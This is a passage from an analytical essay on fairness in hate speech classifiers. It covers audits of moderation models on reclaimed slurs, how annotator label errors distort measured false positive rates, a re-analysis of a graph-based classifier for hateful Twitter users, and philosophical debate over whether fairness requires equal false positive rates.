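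Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's "identity attack" score with the share of annotators who said yes. The first two rows of the table show the average difference between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row shows how well annotators agreed on whether a post used the slur in a reclaimed way, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than random.

| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
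|---|---|---|---|
| Distance if the author is a member | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Distance if the author is an outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Agreement between annotators | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what Black annotators wanted for outsiders and far from what they wanted for Black authors. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. Perspective uses only the text, so a post gets the same score whoever wrote it. The author's identity matters less for the b-word because it is now so common in everyday speech and even in advertising.

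Some of the largest disagreements came from other kinds of missing context. Perspective gave high scores to a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname and to a post that used "fag" in the British sense of "cigarette".

The comparison concerns imagined authors, because the annotators did not know who had written each post. The annotators were also a small, unusual group, whom Chance and colleagues recruited through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers.

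### Two audits from November 2026

Chance and Chang reused these 300 posts to test four general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective for comparison. They asked the general-purpose models to classify each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. For most of the moderation systems, they counted a flag as "derogatory".

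Over all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the annotators' majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The systems did best on the b-word. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only with a longer prompt that defined both terms.

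WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of the three slurs, a false positive rate of 100 percent. Its developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so it may do better on those. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, also flagged reclaimed uses at high rates, especially for the n-word and f-word.

Chance and Chang conclude that moderation systems are worst at understanding language that Black communities have reclaimed. Their results fit that conclusion, but unreliable labels would produce much the same pattern. The annotators agreed most on the b-word and no better than chance on the n-word, the same order as the models' performance. When six people agree only as often as chance predicts, their majority vote is partly arbitrary, and even an ideal model would score poorly against it. The instructions also differed, because annotators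 had to suppose that the author belonged to the community, while the shorter of the two prompts said nothing about the author. Neither objection applies to WildGuard's result, because that model flagged almost everything.

The language models in this audit date from around 2024, and none is among today's leading models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* covers four newer Chinese language models, which the researchers queried in September 2026, and compares results by the group a statement mentions. The test sentences come from HateCheck, a published set of short, invented statements. GLM's 10.4 percent false positive rate for statements about Black people comes from just 13 errors. Eight of these were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, so the raw rates for different groups are based on different sentences.

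For a fairer comparison, the study used 421 templates, 96 of them not hateful, that exist for all seven groups in HateCheck with only the group's name changed. For each template, the researchers took the error for one group and subtracted the average error for the other six, then averaged the differences over all the templates. GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Without the reclaimed slurs, only five errors are left to produce that excess, so it might be little more than chance.

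Dixon and colleagues found in 2017 that an identity word alone could trigger a false positive. That fault has thus largely gone from these models, at least for short, tidy sentences, but reclaimed slurs still trigger false positives.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* attributes most of the raw gap to "benchmark composition", meaning the mix of sentences in the test. This is correct about the model, since the word "Black" itself affects its output only slightly. But the mix of sentences also differs between real groups. If Black users write reclaimed slurs and others rarely do, a classifier that flags those slurs will have a higher FPR for Black users, even if it treats all group names the same. Neither 10.4 percent nor 3.6 points measures that rate, because the first depends on how many slur sentences HateCheck happens to include and the second leaves them out.

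Posts that quote hate speech to object to it raise the same issue. One of the four models, MiniMax, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 such sentences, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups mentioned. Its false positive rates could still differ between groups of authors, because people who are often attacked probably have more attacks to quote.

### How wrong labels distort the measured rate

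When annotators wrongly label a group's harmless posts as hateful, those posts drop out of the measured false positive rate, and any flags on them count as correct. Suppose two groups have each written 1,000 truly harmless posts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmless posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, mislabelled as hateful | 100 | 0 |
| Flags on mislabelled posts | 100 | 0 |
| Flags on correctly labelled posts | 20 | 22 |
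| Measured FPR | 20 / 900 = 2.2% | 22 / 1,000 = 2.2% |
| True FPR | 120 / 1,000 = 12% | 22 / 1,000 = 2.2% |

An auditor would find that this classifier satisfies predictive equality, yet harmless posts by group A are more than five times as likely to be flagged.

The general relation is a weighted average. If *m* is the share of a group's truly harmless posts that annotators mislabel as hateful, and *a* is the share of those mislabelled posts that the classifier flags, then

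true FPR = (1 − *m*) × measured FPR + *m* × *a*

For group A, the true false positive rate is 0.9 × 2.2% + 0.1 × 100% = 12%. The true rate is higher than the measured one whenever the classifier flags mislabelled posts more often than other harmless posts. This is nearly always the case if the classifier learned from annotators who made the same mistakes, because it has learned to flag the kinds of posts they mislabel. Xia and colleagues argued for this reason that the false positive rates measured for AAE are lower bounds.

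They also concluded that a high measured false positive rate for AAE suggests the classifier has exaggerated the annotators' bias as well as copied it, because a false positive in such a data set is a post that even the biased annotators considered acceptable.

The lower bound holds only if annotators err in one direction. If they also label hateful posts as harmless, the classifier's correct flags on those posts are counted as false positives. Suppose annotators label 30 hateful posts as harmless, and the classifier flags 20 of them along with 22 of 1,000 truly harmless posts. Its measured FPR is 42 / 1,030, or 4.1 percent, while its true FPR is 2.2 percent.

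This kind of mistake may be more common when posts are grouped by whom they mention. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to rate the competence of eight social groups and then label 56 posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale, participants labelled 3 percent more of the posts about a group as hate speech, an increase of about 23 percent from the bottom of the scale to the top. They also disagreed more about posts on groups they considered less competent. Expert annotators had already disagreed about all of these posts, so the effect may be weaker for clear cases. Still, the results suggest that people are more likely to label attacks on groups they consider less competent as harmless, which would inflate the measured FPR for posts about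 those groups.

Label errors also make findings of no bias hard to interpret. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 83,077 tweets with information on each author's race and gender. They trained three versions of a classifier, and none had a higher false positive rate for non-white authors than for white ones. All three caught a larger share of the hate posted by non-white authors than of the hate posted by white authors.

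This may mean that the classifiers were fair to non-white authors, and that the findings from 2019 do not extend to every data set. "Non-white" is also a much broader group than AAE speakers. But group A in the example would produce the same pattern. Suppose each group also has 100 truly hateful posts, of which the classifier catches 70. The labels then show 200 hateful posts for group A, of which the classifier catches 170, so group A's measured FNR is 15 percent, compared with 30 percent for group B. Group A's false positives look no worse than group B's and its hateful posts look easier to catch, although its harmless posts are flagged far more often. Only new labels from better-informed annotators could show which explanation is right for Sun's data.

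### Unequal measurements from equal treatment

Labelling errors can also make equal rates look unequal. Suppose a developer repairs the classifier so that it flags only 22 of group A's 1,000 harmless posts, the same number as for group B. Both true rates are now 2.2 percent. If 12 of those 22 posts are among the 100 that annotators mislabelled as hateful, the measured rate for group A is 10 / 900, or 1.1 percent, half of group B's.

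An auditor who required equal measured rates, or who used the ratio test with a limit of 0.8, would reject the repaired classifier and accept the original. The false negative rate would make the repair look even worse. The repaired classifier catches 70 of group A's 100 truly hateful posts, the same number as before, but 200 posts are labeled hateful and the classifier flags only 82 of those. Group A's measured FNR therefore rises from 15 to 59 percent.

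When annotators have mislabelled one group's posts, a classifier that treats groups equally can therefore have a lower measured FPR for that group. This is a reason to accept unequal measured rates without giving anyone's errors more weight. People who believe that a wrongful flag is equally bad for everyone can accept it, as can people who insist on strict predictive equality in the true rates.

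This explanation depends on evidence about the labels. An auditor would need people who know the dialect or community to relabel a sample of the group's posts, and would then estimate *m* and *a* from the new labels. Without that evidence, anyone could explain away any gap by blaming the annotators. For AAE, Sap's experiment gives some grounds for thinking *m* is substantial, at least for offensive language. For reclaimed slurs, the estimate may never be precise, because members of the same community often disagree about whether a post is harmless.

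The formula also limits how large a gap label errors can explain. If group A's measured FPR is zero, its true FPR is *m* × *a*, which cannot be more than *m*. Suppose the classifier flags 5 percent of group B's harmless posts and group B's labels are correct. The true rates can then be equal only if annotators mislabelled at least 5 percent of group A's harmless posts. If they mislabelled fewer, group A has a lower true FPR, and the difference needs some other justification.

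## A classifier that wrongly flagged no African-American users

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven classifiers to find hateful Twitter users, and compared the false positive rates of several of them for African-American users and for everyone else. A classifier that used only text and account data wrongly flagged 20.3 percent of non-hateful African-American users and 14.8 percent of other non-hateful users. Their best classifier, which also used data on who had retweeted whom, wrongly flagged no African-American users and 11.1 percent of the others. This difference greatly violates strict predictive equality, but it favours the group that such classifiers have usually treated worse.

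### The labelled users

Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues collected the data for *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018). In October 2017 they gathered nearly 2.3 million retweet links and the tweets of 100,386 users. A random sample of these users would have contained very few hateful ones, and a search for slurs would have brought in many people who use them harmlessly. They therefore started from 23 terms mostly used in hateful contexts, such as "white genocide" and "holohoax", and left out the n-word, which many people use innocently.

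Each user who had written one of the terms got a score of 1 and everybody else got 0. A program then twice replaced each user's score with the average of that score and the scores of the people the user had retweeted. Ribeiro and colleagues sampled up to 1,500 users from each of four score bands, so the sample included people who had never used any of the terms but were close to people who had.

Paid online workers looked at each user's whole profile and judged whether the account endorsed content that humiliates or insults a group, or supported the narratives of hate groups. Three workers judged each user, or up to five if the first three disagreed. They labelled 544 of the 4,972 users (10.9 percent) hateful. This share is high because of how the sample was drawn, so it does not measure how common hateful users were on Twitter.

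### Inferring who is African-American

Twitter did not record its users' race, so Ahmed and colleagues inferred it from dialect. They used a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which Sap and colleagues later used to sort tweets. Ahmed and colleagues averaged the model's scores for Black-aligned language over each user's tweets and classed the 168 users with averages above 0.8 as African-American. The lead author then checked these users by hand, mostly from their text alone, and removed 32. Of the remaining 136, 8 were labelled "hateful".

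The model probably missed quite a few African-American users, since a cut-off of 0.8 selects people who write in AAE nearly all the time, and nobody checked the remaining users for them. So the study compares 136 heavy users of AAE with everybody else, including any Black users who write in standard English. This is a reasonable way to look for dialect bias, but the 20.3 percent rate may well be higher than the rate for African-American users in general.

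Ahmed and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97 percent to support the method and credit the figure to Blodgett and colleagues. It comes instead from *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* (2018), in which Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained new classifiers on tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had released, then tested them against labels derived from Blodgett and colleagues' model. The figure is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing would get 50 percent. On Twitter users who had stated their race in a survey, the AUC for African Americans was only 73 percent for one version and 80 percent for another. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar concluded that such predictions are useful in aggregate but not good enough for individuals.

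The 2021 preprint by Ahmed and colleagues gives the 73 percent figure and discusses these problems at some length, but the version published in 2022 leaves out that discussion.

### How the network enters the classifier

The simpler classifiers received a list of 300 numbers for each user, which was the average of the word representations in the user's tweets, plus account data such as follower counts. One neural network also received hand-made network features, such as how central the user was in the retweet network and the average traits of the user's immediate neighbours.

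The other three classifiers were versions of GraphSAGE, a neural network for data with links. It takes a sample of a user's neighbours, combines their features into one list of numbers, and merges that list with the user's own. It can repeat this for the neighbours' neighbours. To combine the features, one version averages them, one takes the strongest signal, and one learns how much each neighbour should count. Training sets the weights in all three, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of a neighbourhood matter.

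Neighbours are informative because hateful users retweet each other. Ribeiro and colleagues found that 41 percent of hateful users' retweets were of other hateful users. Ahmed and colleagues also hoped the network might help a classifier interpret a word like the n-word without the author's race as an input, because African-American users of social media are often connected to one another. They used inferred race only to compare the classifiers' errors afterwards.

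### The published rates

The table gives false positive rates, with the number of users wrongly flagged in brackets. F1 combines precision and the share of hateful users caught into one score. Both F1 and the AUC cover all 4,972 users.

| Classifier | FPR, African-American | FPR, others | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, text and account data | 20.3% (26) | 14.8% (660) | 51.7 | 88.2 |
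| The same with hand-made network features | 10.2% (13) | 10.5% (465) | 54.2 | 87.2 |
| GraphSAGE, strongest signal | 3.9% (5) | 15.7% (680) | 53.4 | 90.2 |
| GraphSAGE, attention | 0.7% (1) | 15.3% (662) | 54.3 | 90.8 |
| GraphSAGE, average | 0.0% (0) | 11.1% (492) | 57.5 | 90.8 |

There were 128 non-hateful African-American users and about 4,300 others. Dividing the counts by 4,300 gives different rates for the others in some rows: 15.3 percent for the first classifier, 10.8 for the second and 11.4 for the last. These differences are too small to matter much.

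The last classifier wrongly flagged fewer users in both groups than the first did, so African-American users did not gain at anyone else's expense. But compared with the second classifier, it wrongly flagged 13 fewer African-American users and 27 more of the others, though it also caught roughly 44 more hateful users.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledged that the rates in the last row are a problem under strict equality. But they argued that fairness also depends on broader moral principles, citing Leben on how some errors do more social harm than others. They added that an unequal rate could help correct past bias against African-American speech.

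The two versions of the paper differ on whether anyone had decided to give this group's false positive rate more weight. In the preprint, "a normative decision is made" to do so, while in the published paper such a decision "could be made". The published wording fits the method better, because Ahmed and colleagues describe no weighting by race. They did weight the hateful and normal classes, to make up for the small number of hateful users. The gap in false positive rates emerged from training, and they offered the moral argument afterwards as a reason to accept it.

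### Could the gaps be chance?

With 128 users, a few more or fewer errors would change the rate substantially. Ahmed and colleagues warn that the group is small but give no significance tests, though the counts in their table are enough to run some simple ones.

If a classifier's true false positive rate for a group is *p* and its errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags none of 128 users is (1 − *p*)^128. This probability falls to 2.5 percent when *p* is about 2.8 percent, the upper end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval. The result of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 percent, but not with the 11.4 percent rate for the other users, at which zero errors would occur about once in five million tries.

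Those odds are too extreme, because the errors are probably not independent. A network classifier that clears one member of a close community is likely to clear that person's neighbours too. However, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if nine in ten people in the population get a certain outcome, a group in which everyone gets it needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. The reversed gap would therefore probably still be significant even if the 128 users counted as only about 35 independent ones.

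The original gap, which the network data was supposed to fix, is much less certain. The text classifier wrongly flagged 26 African-American users, and at the other users' rate it would have wrongly flagged about 20. Neither the published gap of 5.5 percentage points (p ≈ 0.09) nor the recalculated gap of 5.0 points (p ≈ 0.13) is significant at the 5 percent level. The true false positive rate for African-American users could be anywhere from about 14 to 28 percent, which includes the rate for everyone else.

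This result doesn't show that the text classifier was unbiased. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, the study would have needed about 500 non-hateful African-American users. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased? (2020)* argues that small samples often can't show whether a classifier is biased. Earlier studies with far more tweets are better evidence than these 26 users, and they make some bias against AAE likely.

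### Could wrong labels or base rates explain the reversed gap?

Ahmed and colleagues read the tweets of 20 false positives chosen at random from the whole data set and decided that 5 of these users were hateful after all. If a quarter of the 492 false positives among the other users were also mislabelled, those users' false positive rate would fall from 11.4 to about 9 percent. If half were, the rate would be about 6 percent, still well above 2.8 percent. Twitter's later suspensions also suggest some mislabelling. Within a few months, Twitter had suspended 23 of the false positives, about 5 percent, compared with 0.9 percent of all users labelled normal, though the reasons for the suspensions are unknown.

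Base rates account for some of the gap. In this sample, 5.9 percent of the African-American users were labeled "hateful", compared with 11.1 percent of the others. By Chouldechova's equation, a classifier with equal precision and equal catch rates in both groups would have a false positive rate for African-American users about half that for the others. It would still wrongly flag about seven African-American users rather than none.

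### The eight users labelled hateful

The published tables don't list how many hateful African-American users each classifier correctly flagged, but readers can calculate this from the preprint, which gives each classifier's accuracy on the 136 users (the share of its predictions that matched the labels). Multiplying the share that didn't match by 136 gives the total number of errors, and subtracting the false positives leaves the false negatives.

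| Classifier | Accuracy on the 136 | Errors | False positives | Missed, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and account data | 80.9% | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| With hand-made network features | 86.0% | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| GraphSAGE, strongest signal | 91.7% | about 11 | 5 | about 6 |
| GraphSAGE, attention | 93.9% | about 8 | 1 | about 7 |
| GraphSAGE, average | 94.2% | about 8 | 0 | 8 |

The text classifier caught all eight African-American users labelled hateful. The best classifier missed all eight and wrongly flagged no one else, so it flagged nobody in the group. Some of the accuracies don't match a whole number of users (8 errors would give 94.1 percent, not 94.2), perhaps because they are averages over the five rounds of testing, but no other whole number comes closer. The wording of the two versions also supports the calculation. The preprint describes half of the African-American users *labelled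 hateful* as wrongly labelled, while the published paper describes half of the *false negatives* that way. Both can refer to the same users only if the classifier missed everyone labelled hateful.

A program that never flagged anyone would have classified 128 of the 136 African-American users correctly, or 94.1 percent. The best classifier's accuracy on this group is therefore no evidence that it can tell hateful users from the rest.

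The classifier caught 76.8 percent of hateful users overall, which works out to about 78 percent of those who weren't African-American, so one would expect it to catch six of the eight African-American users labeled hateful. But those eight labels are doubtful. Ahmed and colleagues read the users' tweets and judged that four were normal users whose dialect had misled the annotators. Of the other four, one had posted anti-LGBT hate and been suspended by Twitter. The remaining three had either posted offensive content, which may not amount to hate, or expressed hate implicitly.

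If four of the eight users were truly hateful, a classifier that catches 78 percent of hateful users would miss all four about once in 400 times. If only two were, it would miss both about once in 20. This gives some reason to think that the classifier overlooks hateful African-American users, but the evidence comes from only two to four people.

The same relabelling makes the text classifier look worse. Four of its eight correct flags become false positives, so it wrongly flags 30 of 132 harmless users, or 23 percent, and catches at most four hateful ones. The best classifier's false positive rate stays at zero because it flagged nobody in the group. Mislabelling within the group therefore cannot explain the reversed gap. A platform choosing between the two classifiers for this group might reasonably prefer the best classifier.

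### Why it may have flagged nobody

The false positives among the other users may help explain this result. More than half of them had hateful neighbours in the retweet network, compared with 3 percent of the users correctly classified as normal. Ahmed and colleagues call this guilt by association. It could also work in reverse, so that someone whose neighbours are nearly all normal is classified as normal whatever they write.

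If African-American users mostly retweeted each other and few of them were hateful, the classifier might have learned to treat the whole community as normal. It would then be less likely to flag a harmless user who writes in AAE, but also less likely to flag the user who posted anti-LGBT hate. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports that graph neural networks built on the assumption that similar people connect amplify bias in the users' features more than other designs do. In a community with more hateful members, the same mechanism could lead the classifier to wrongly flag harmless members because of their connections. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by hiding these 136 users' connections from the trained classifier.

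### The most accurate and the fairest

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that "the fairest classifier is also the most accurate one". The claim about accuracy holds by the measures they prefer, since the averaging version of GraphSAGE had the highest F1 and tied for the highest AUC. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here, because the classifier matched the labels for 87.4 percent of all users, while a program that flagged nobody would have matched them for 89.1 percent.

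Whether this classifier was the fairest depends on how one reads predictive equality. On the one-sided reading, four of the five classifiers in the table pass, and the best one has the lowest false positive rate for African-American users. On the strict reading, the fairest is the neural network with hand-made features, whose false positive rates of 10.2 and 10.5 percent are almost equal. It is also less accurate, with an F1 of 54.2 against 57.5. So by the published paper's own standard, the most accurate classifier is not the fairest.

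The best classifier does even worse if false negatives count. It caught none of the African-American users labelled hateful and 78 percent of the other users labelled hateful, which is far from equalized odds. Its false positive rate for African-American users is zero only because it flagged none of them. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, a graph network that did well on demographic parity and equal opportunity by classifying nearly every customer in a credit data set as a defaulter. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that fairness adjustments to a college's system for predicting student success moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them.

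A better test would hold the false positive rate fixed and compare how many hateful users each classifier catches. CSIRO's *Closing in on online hate speech with graph machine learning* reports this comparison for Twitter users as a whole. At a false positive rate of about 2 percent, GraphSAGE caught 38 percent of the hateful users and a simpler model without network data caught 25 percent, so network data seems to improve detection in general. The same comparison for African-American users would require the classifier's scores and many more than eight hateful users. It would show whether the classifier gives hateful members of the group higher scores than harmless ones, or gives all of them low scores.

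## Whether fairness requires equal false positive rates

Ahmed and colleagues' best classifier fails strict predictive equality. How much this matters depends on whether fairness requires equal false positive rates. Most philosophers who have examined this requirement closely think it is too strict, too weak, or both, though many people find it obvious.

### The argument for equal rates

Equal false positive rates seem to follow from more familiar ideas:

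1. Someone who has written nothing hateful has a claim not to be flagged.
2. Every classifier makes mistakes, so such a person runs a risk of being flagged anyway, and that risk is a burden.
3. The size of this burden should not depend on a person's race, religion or similar group.
4. So people who have written nothing hateful should face the same risk in every group, which means that false positive rates should be equal.

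Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that people who are alike in the features that justify treating people differently should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their socially salient but morally arbitrary traits. In moderation, the feature that justifies removing a post is its hatefulness. Two people whose posts are not hateful are alike in that respect, so they should have the same chance of having a post removed.

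The claim is weak when a flag does no harm, as with the list of people to be offered preventive help. In *Just Machines*, Castro uses a similar case to argue against predictive equality. A system that offers defendants free anger management counselling wrongly selects a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. This seems fair, because anyone selected can decline.

Even a user's claim against mistaken removal can't be absolute, because then no platform could use an imperfect classifier. It is a claim to have the user's interests properly weighed against those of the people whom hate speech harms. Critics of requiring equal false positive rates can accept this, but they object to how the argument measures risk and to the idea that a difference between two groups' rates shows that the burden depends on group membership.

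### Long's objection: the rate is not anyone's risk

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long describes a teacher grading papers from two discussion sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B. The teacher uses the same rubric for everyone, and in each section, one in five of the papers given a B deserves an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
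| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B (FPR) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as a good student in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, since the teacher would have applied the same rubric to his paper and given it the same grade. Suppose the teacher had graded Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them by mistake. Section 1's false positive rate would be 15 percent, still far below Section 2's, yet Filbert should then be glad to be in Section 2.

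Long argues that if a higher false positive rate gives a group's members no reason to wish they belonged to another group, it also gives them no grounds to complain that the procedure is unfair. If nobody has such a complaint, Long concludes, the unequal rates are not in themselves unfair.

He suspects that some of the criterion's appeal comes from ambiguous wording, because "the share of people wrongly called high risk" could mean either the false positive rate or the share of high-risk labels that are wrong. The confusion is common. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the second, which is 1 minus precision.

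Long attributes another part of the appeal of equal false positive rates to a comparison with lotteries. If an organiser knows that 150 people are all fit for a trip but has only 120 places, fairness requires giving each of them the same chance of being left out. Hate speech detection is different because the platform doesn't know which posts are harmless. If it did, it would have no reason to remove any of them.

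Long is right that the 40 percent, an average over ten papers, is not Filbert's personal risk. His own chance of a B depended on how his paper looked to the teacher. But Long's preferred figure, the 20 percent chance that a B is wrong, isn't Filbert's risk either. It applies only once the teacher has given a B, and a student who knows his paper deserves an A wants to know how likely he is to get a B.

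The example also assumes that Section 2's A papers look more like B papers than Section 1's do, which matters for hate speech. Otherwise, one rubric could not give Bs to 10 percent of the A papers in Section 1 and 40 percent in Section 2. Such a difference is natural for traits that come in degrees. Long's other example is a predictor that guesses from people's stride whether they are over six feet tall. Men under six feet are on average closer to six feet than women under six feet, so the predictor wrongly picks out a larger share of them.

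In hate speech detection, a difference in base rates need not produce a gap in false positives. One group could write twice as many hateful posts as another while its harmless posts were worded exactly like everybody else's. A classifier that read only the text and used one threshold would then flag the same share of harmless posts in both groups, and its precision would differ instead. Chouldechova's equation limits which combinations of rates are possible, but it allows this one. If such a classifier flags one group's harmless posts more often, then, chance aside, those posts must be worded differently. For AAE, that difference is largely the dialect, and a harmless sentence in AAE is no closer to being hateful than its equivalent in standard English.

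### Hedden's coins and rooms

Another well-known counterexample, from Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), replaces people's conduct with coin tosses. Each person gets a biased coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads, and a predictor predicts heads if the labeled chance is above 0.5.

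| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Expected heads | 10 | 10 |
| Expected tails | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| Of these, expected tails | 3 | 4 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |

The predictor ignores the rooms and uses everything there is to know about each coin. Nobody in Room B seems to have been treated unfairly, but the false positive rates differ.

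The false positive rates differ because Room B has more coins that could easily land either way, not because of the base rates, which are equal. A variant of the example also corrects Long's claim that, with calibrated scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. If one of Room A's 0.125 coins is replaced with a 0.75 coin, Room A has the higher base rate, at 53 percent, but its false positive rate is only about 35 percent, still lower than Room B's.

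The case translates easily into hate speech. Suppose a platform assigns users at random to two forums and looks at twenty posts from each. Each post's label now gives the share of posts with the same wording that turn out to be hateful once the author's meaning is known. Forum B happens to contain more ambiguous sarcasm. A classifier given these shares that flagged every post above 0.5 would wrongly flag 30 percent of the harmless posts in Forum A and 40 percent in Forum B. It would treat the same wording the same way in both forums, and members of Forum B would have no obvious complaint against it.

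*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They point out that the predictions in Hedden's case are based on each coin's own chance, whereas machine learning uses data about other people to make predictions about one person. They think fairness criteria are meant for predictions of the second kind. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers with a modified case in which each coin's label is based on how earlier coins from the same factory run landed, and the predictions decide who gets some scarce good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. The predictor now infers from other cases, and it still seems fair.

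A critic could also object that rooms have no social meaning. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore adapt an example by the philosopher Fabian Beigang that uses religion. A court system treats youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes. Muslims tend to be younger than Christians in one county and older in another, so innocent Muslims are more likely than innocent Christians to be convicted in the first county and less likely in the second. If unequal rates meant bias, the same system would be biased against Muslims in the first county and against Christians in the second. The system may be unfair to the young, but a defendant's religion has no influence on its verdicts.

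These cases refute the idea that unequal false positive rates are always unfair. They apply less directly to existing hate classifiers, because Hedden's labels contain all the information anyone could have and the text of a post does not. When a classifier gives a possibly sarcastic post a 60 percent chance of being hateful, the post's author still either meant it or didn't, and people who know the author's community can often tell which. If a classifier gives one group's posts uncertain scores only because its developers had too few examples of that group's speech, the group has a complaint that people in Room B don't have.

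Long allows for such complaints, since he accepts that a calibrated procedure can still expose people to more error than necessary. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone made avoidable error central to their 2023 account of fairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for advantaged groups.

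### Equal rates from a biased classifier

Equal false positive rates can also conceal unfair treatment. Di Bello and colleagues describe a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones on the same evidence. Local prosecutors charge white people only when the evidence is strong but charge Black people even when it is weak. Many Black defendants are therefore obviously innocent, and the jury acquits them. These easy acquittals lower the false conviction rate for Black defendants until it matches the rate for white ones, even though the jury is biased.

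Something similar could happen on a platform that reviews only the posts that users report. Suppose users report group A's posts only when they look bad, but report group B's posts with little reason. Suppose also that the classifier is more likely to flag a borderline post if it comes from group B.

| Harmless posts under review | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline posts | 100 | 100 |
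| Borderline posts flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Obviously harmless posts | 0 | 100 |
| Obviously harmless posts flagged | 0 | 0 |
| FPR | 20 / 100 = 20% | 40 / 200 = 20% |

An audit of the reviewed posts would show that the classifier satisfies predictive equality, even though it is twice as likely to flag a borderline harmless post if someone in group B wrote it.

Di Bello and colleagues try to repair the criterion instead of giving it up. Their principle, causal equal protection, requires that

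P(flag | do(group A), do(not hateful)) = P(flag | do(group B), do(not hateful))

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and stands for an intervention. The ordinary criterion compares the harmless members of the two groups as they actually are. This version measures how a harmless person's chance of being flagged would change if that person had belonged to the other group, with all the differences that would have caused, such as a different dialect. Hedden's predictor passes because room membership causes nothing. The court system also passes with respect to religion, but the biased jury fails.

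For hate speech, causal equal protection often rules out the same gaps that worry supporters of predictive equality. For example, the classifier of Davidson and colleagues treated the n-word almost identically whoever wrote it, so it flagged more tweets by the group that used the word more. On Long's reasoning, a Black user flagged for a harmless use has no complaint about the group's higher rate, because the same tweet from a white user would have been flagged too. Under causal equal protection, the user does have a complaint, because growing up in a community that uses the word harmlessly makes a person more likely to write it and therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged.

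The principle can require a decision-maker to take race into account. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a city where segregation has left many Black residents living near high-crime areas. Witnesses honestly report seeing Black residents, including innocent ones, near crime scenes more often. A court could cancel this effect by giving such testimony less weight against Black defendants. A platform could do the equivalent by treating certain words as weaker evidence of hate when the author is Black.

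Causal criteria also have problems. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to say precisely what it would mean for someone's race to be different. They also report that one prominent causal criterion often permits only algorithms that make the same decision about everyone. Di Bello and colleagues use a different criterion, but they acknowledge that race may be too complex to treat as a single cause and leave open how far their principle applies outside criminal trials.

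### What it costs to equalize rates

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also object, on more practical grounds, that forcing error rates to be equal can harm members of every group. They estimated diabetes risk from a survey of about 18,000 American adults. Earlier medical research suggests that screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5 percent. With that threshold for everyone, the model fails to recommend screening for 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with diabetes.

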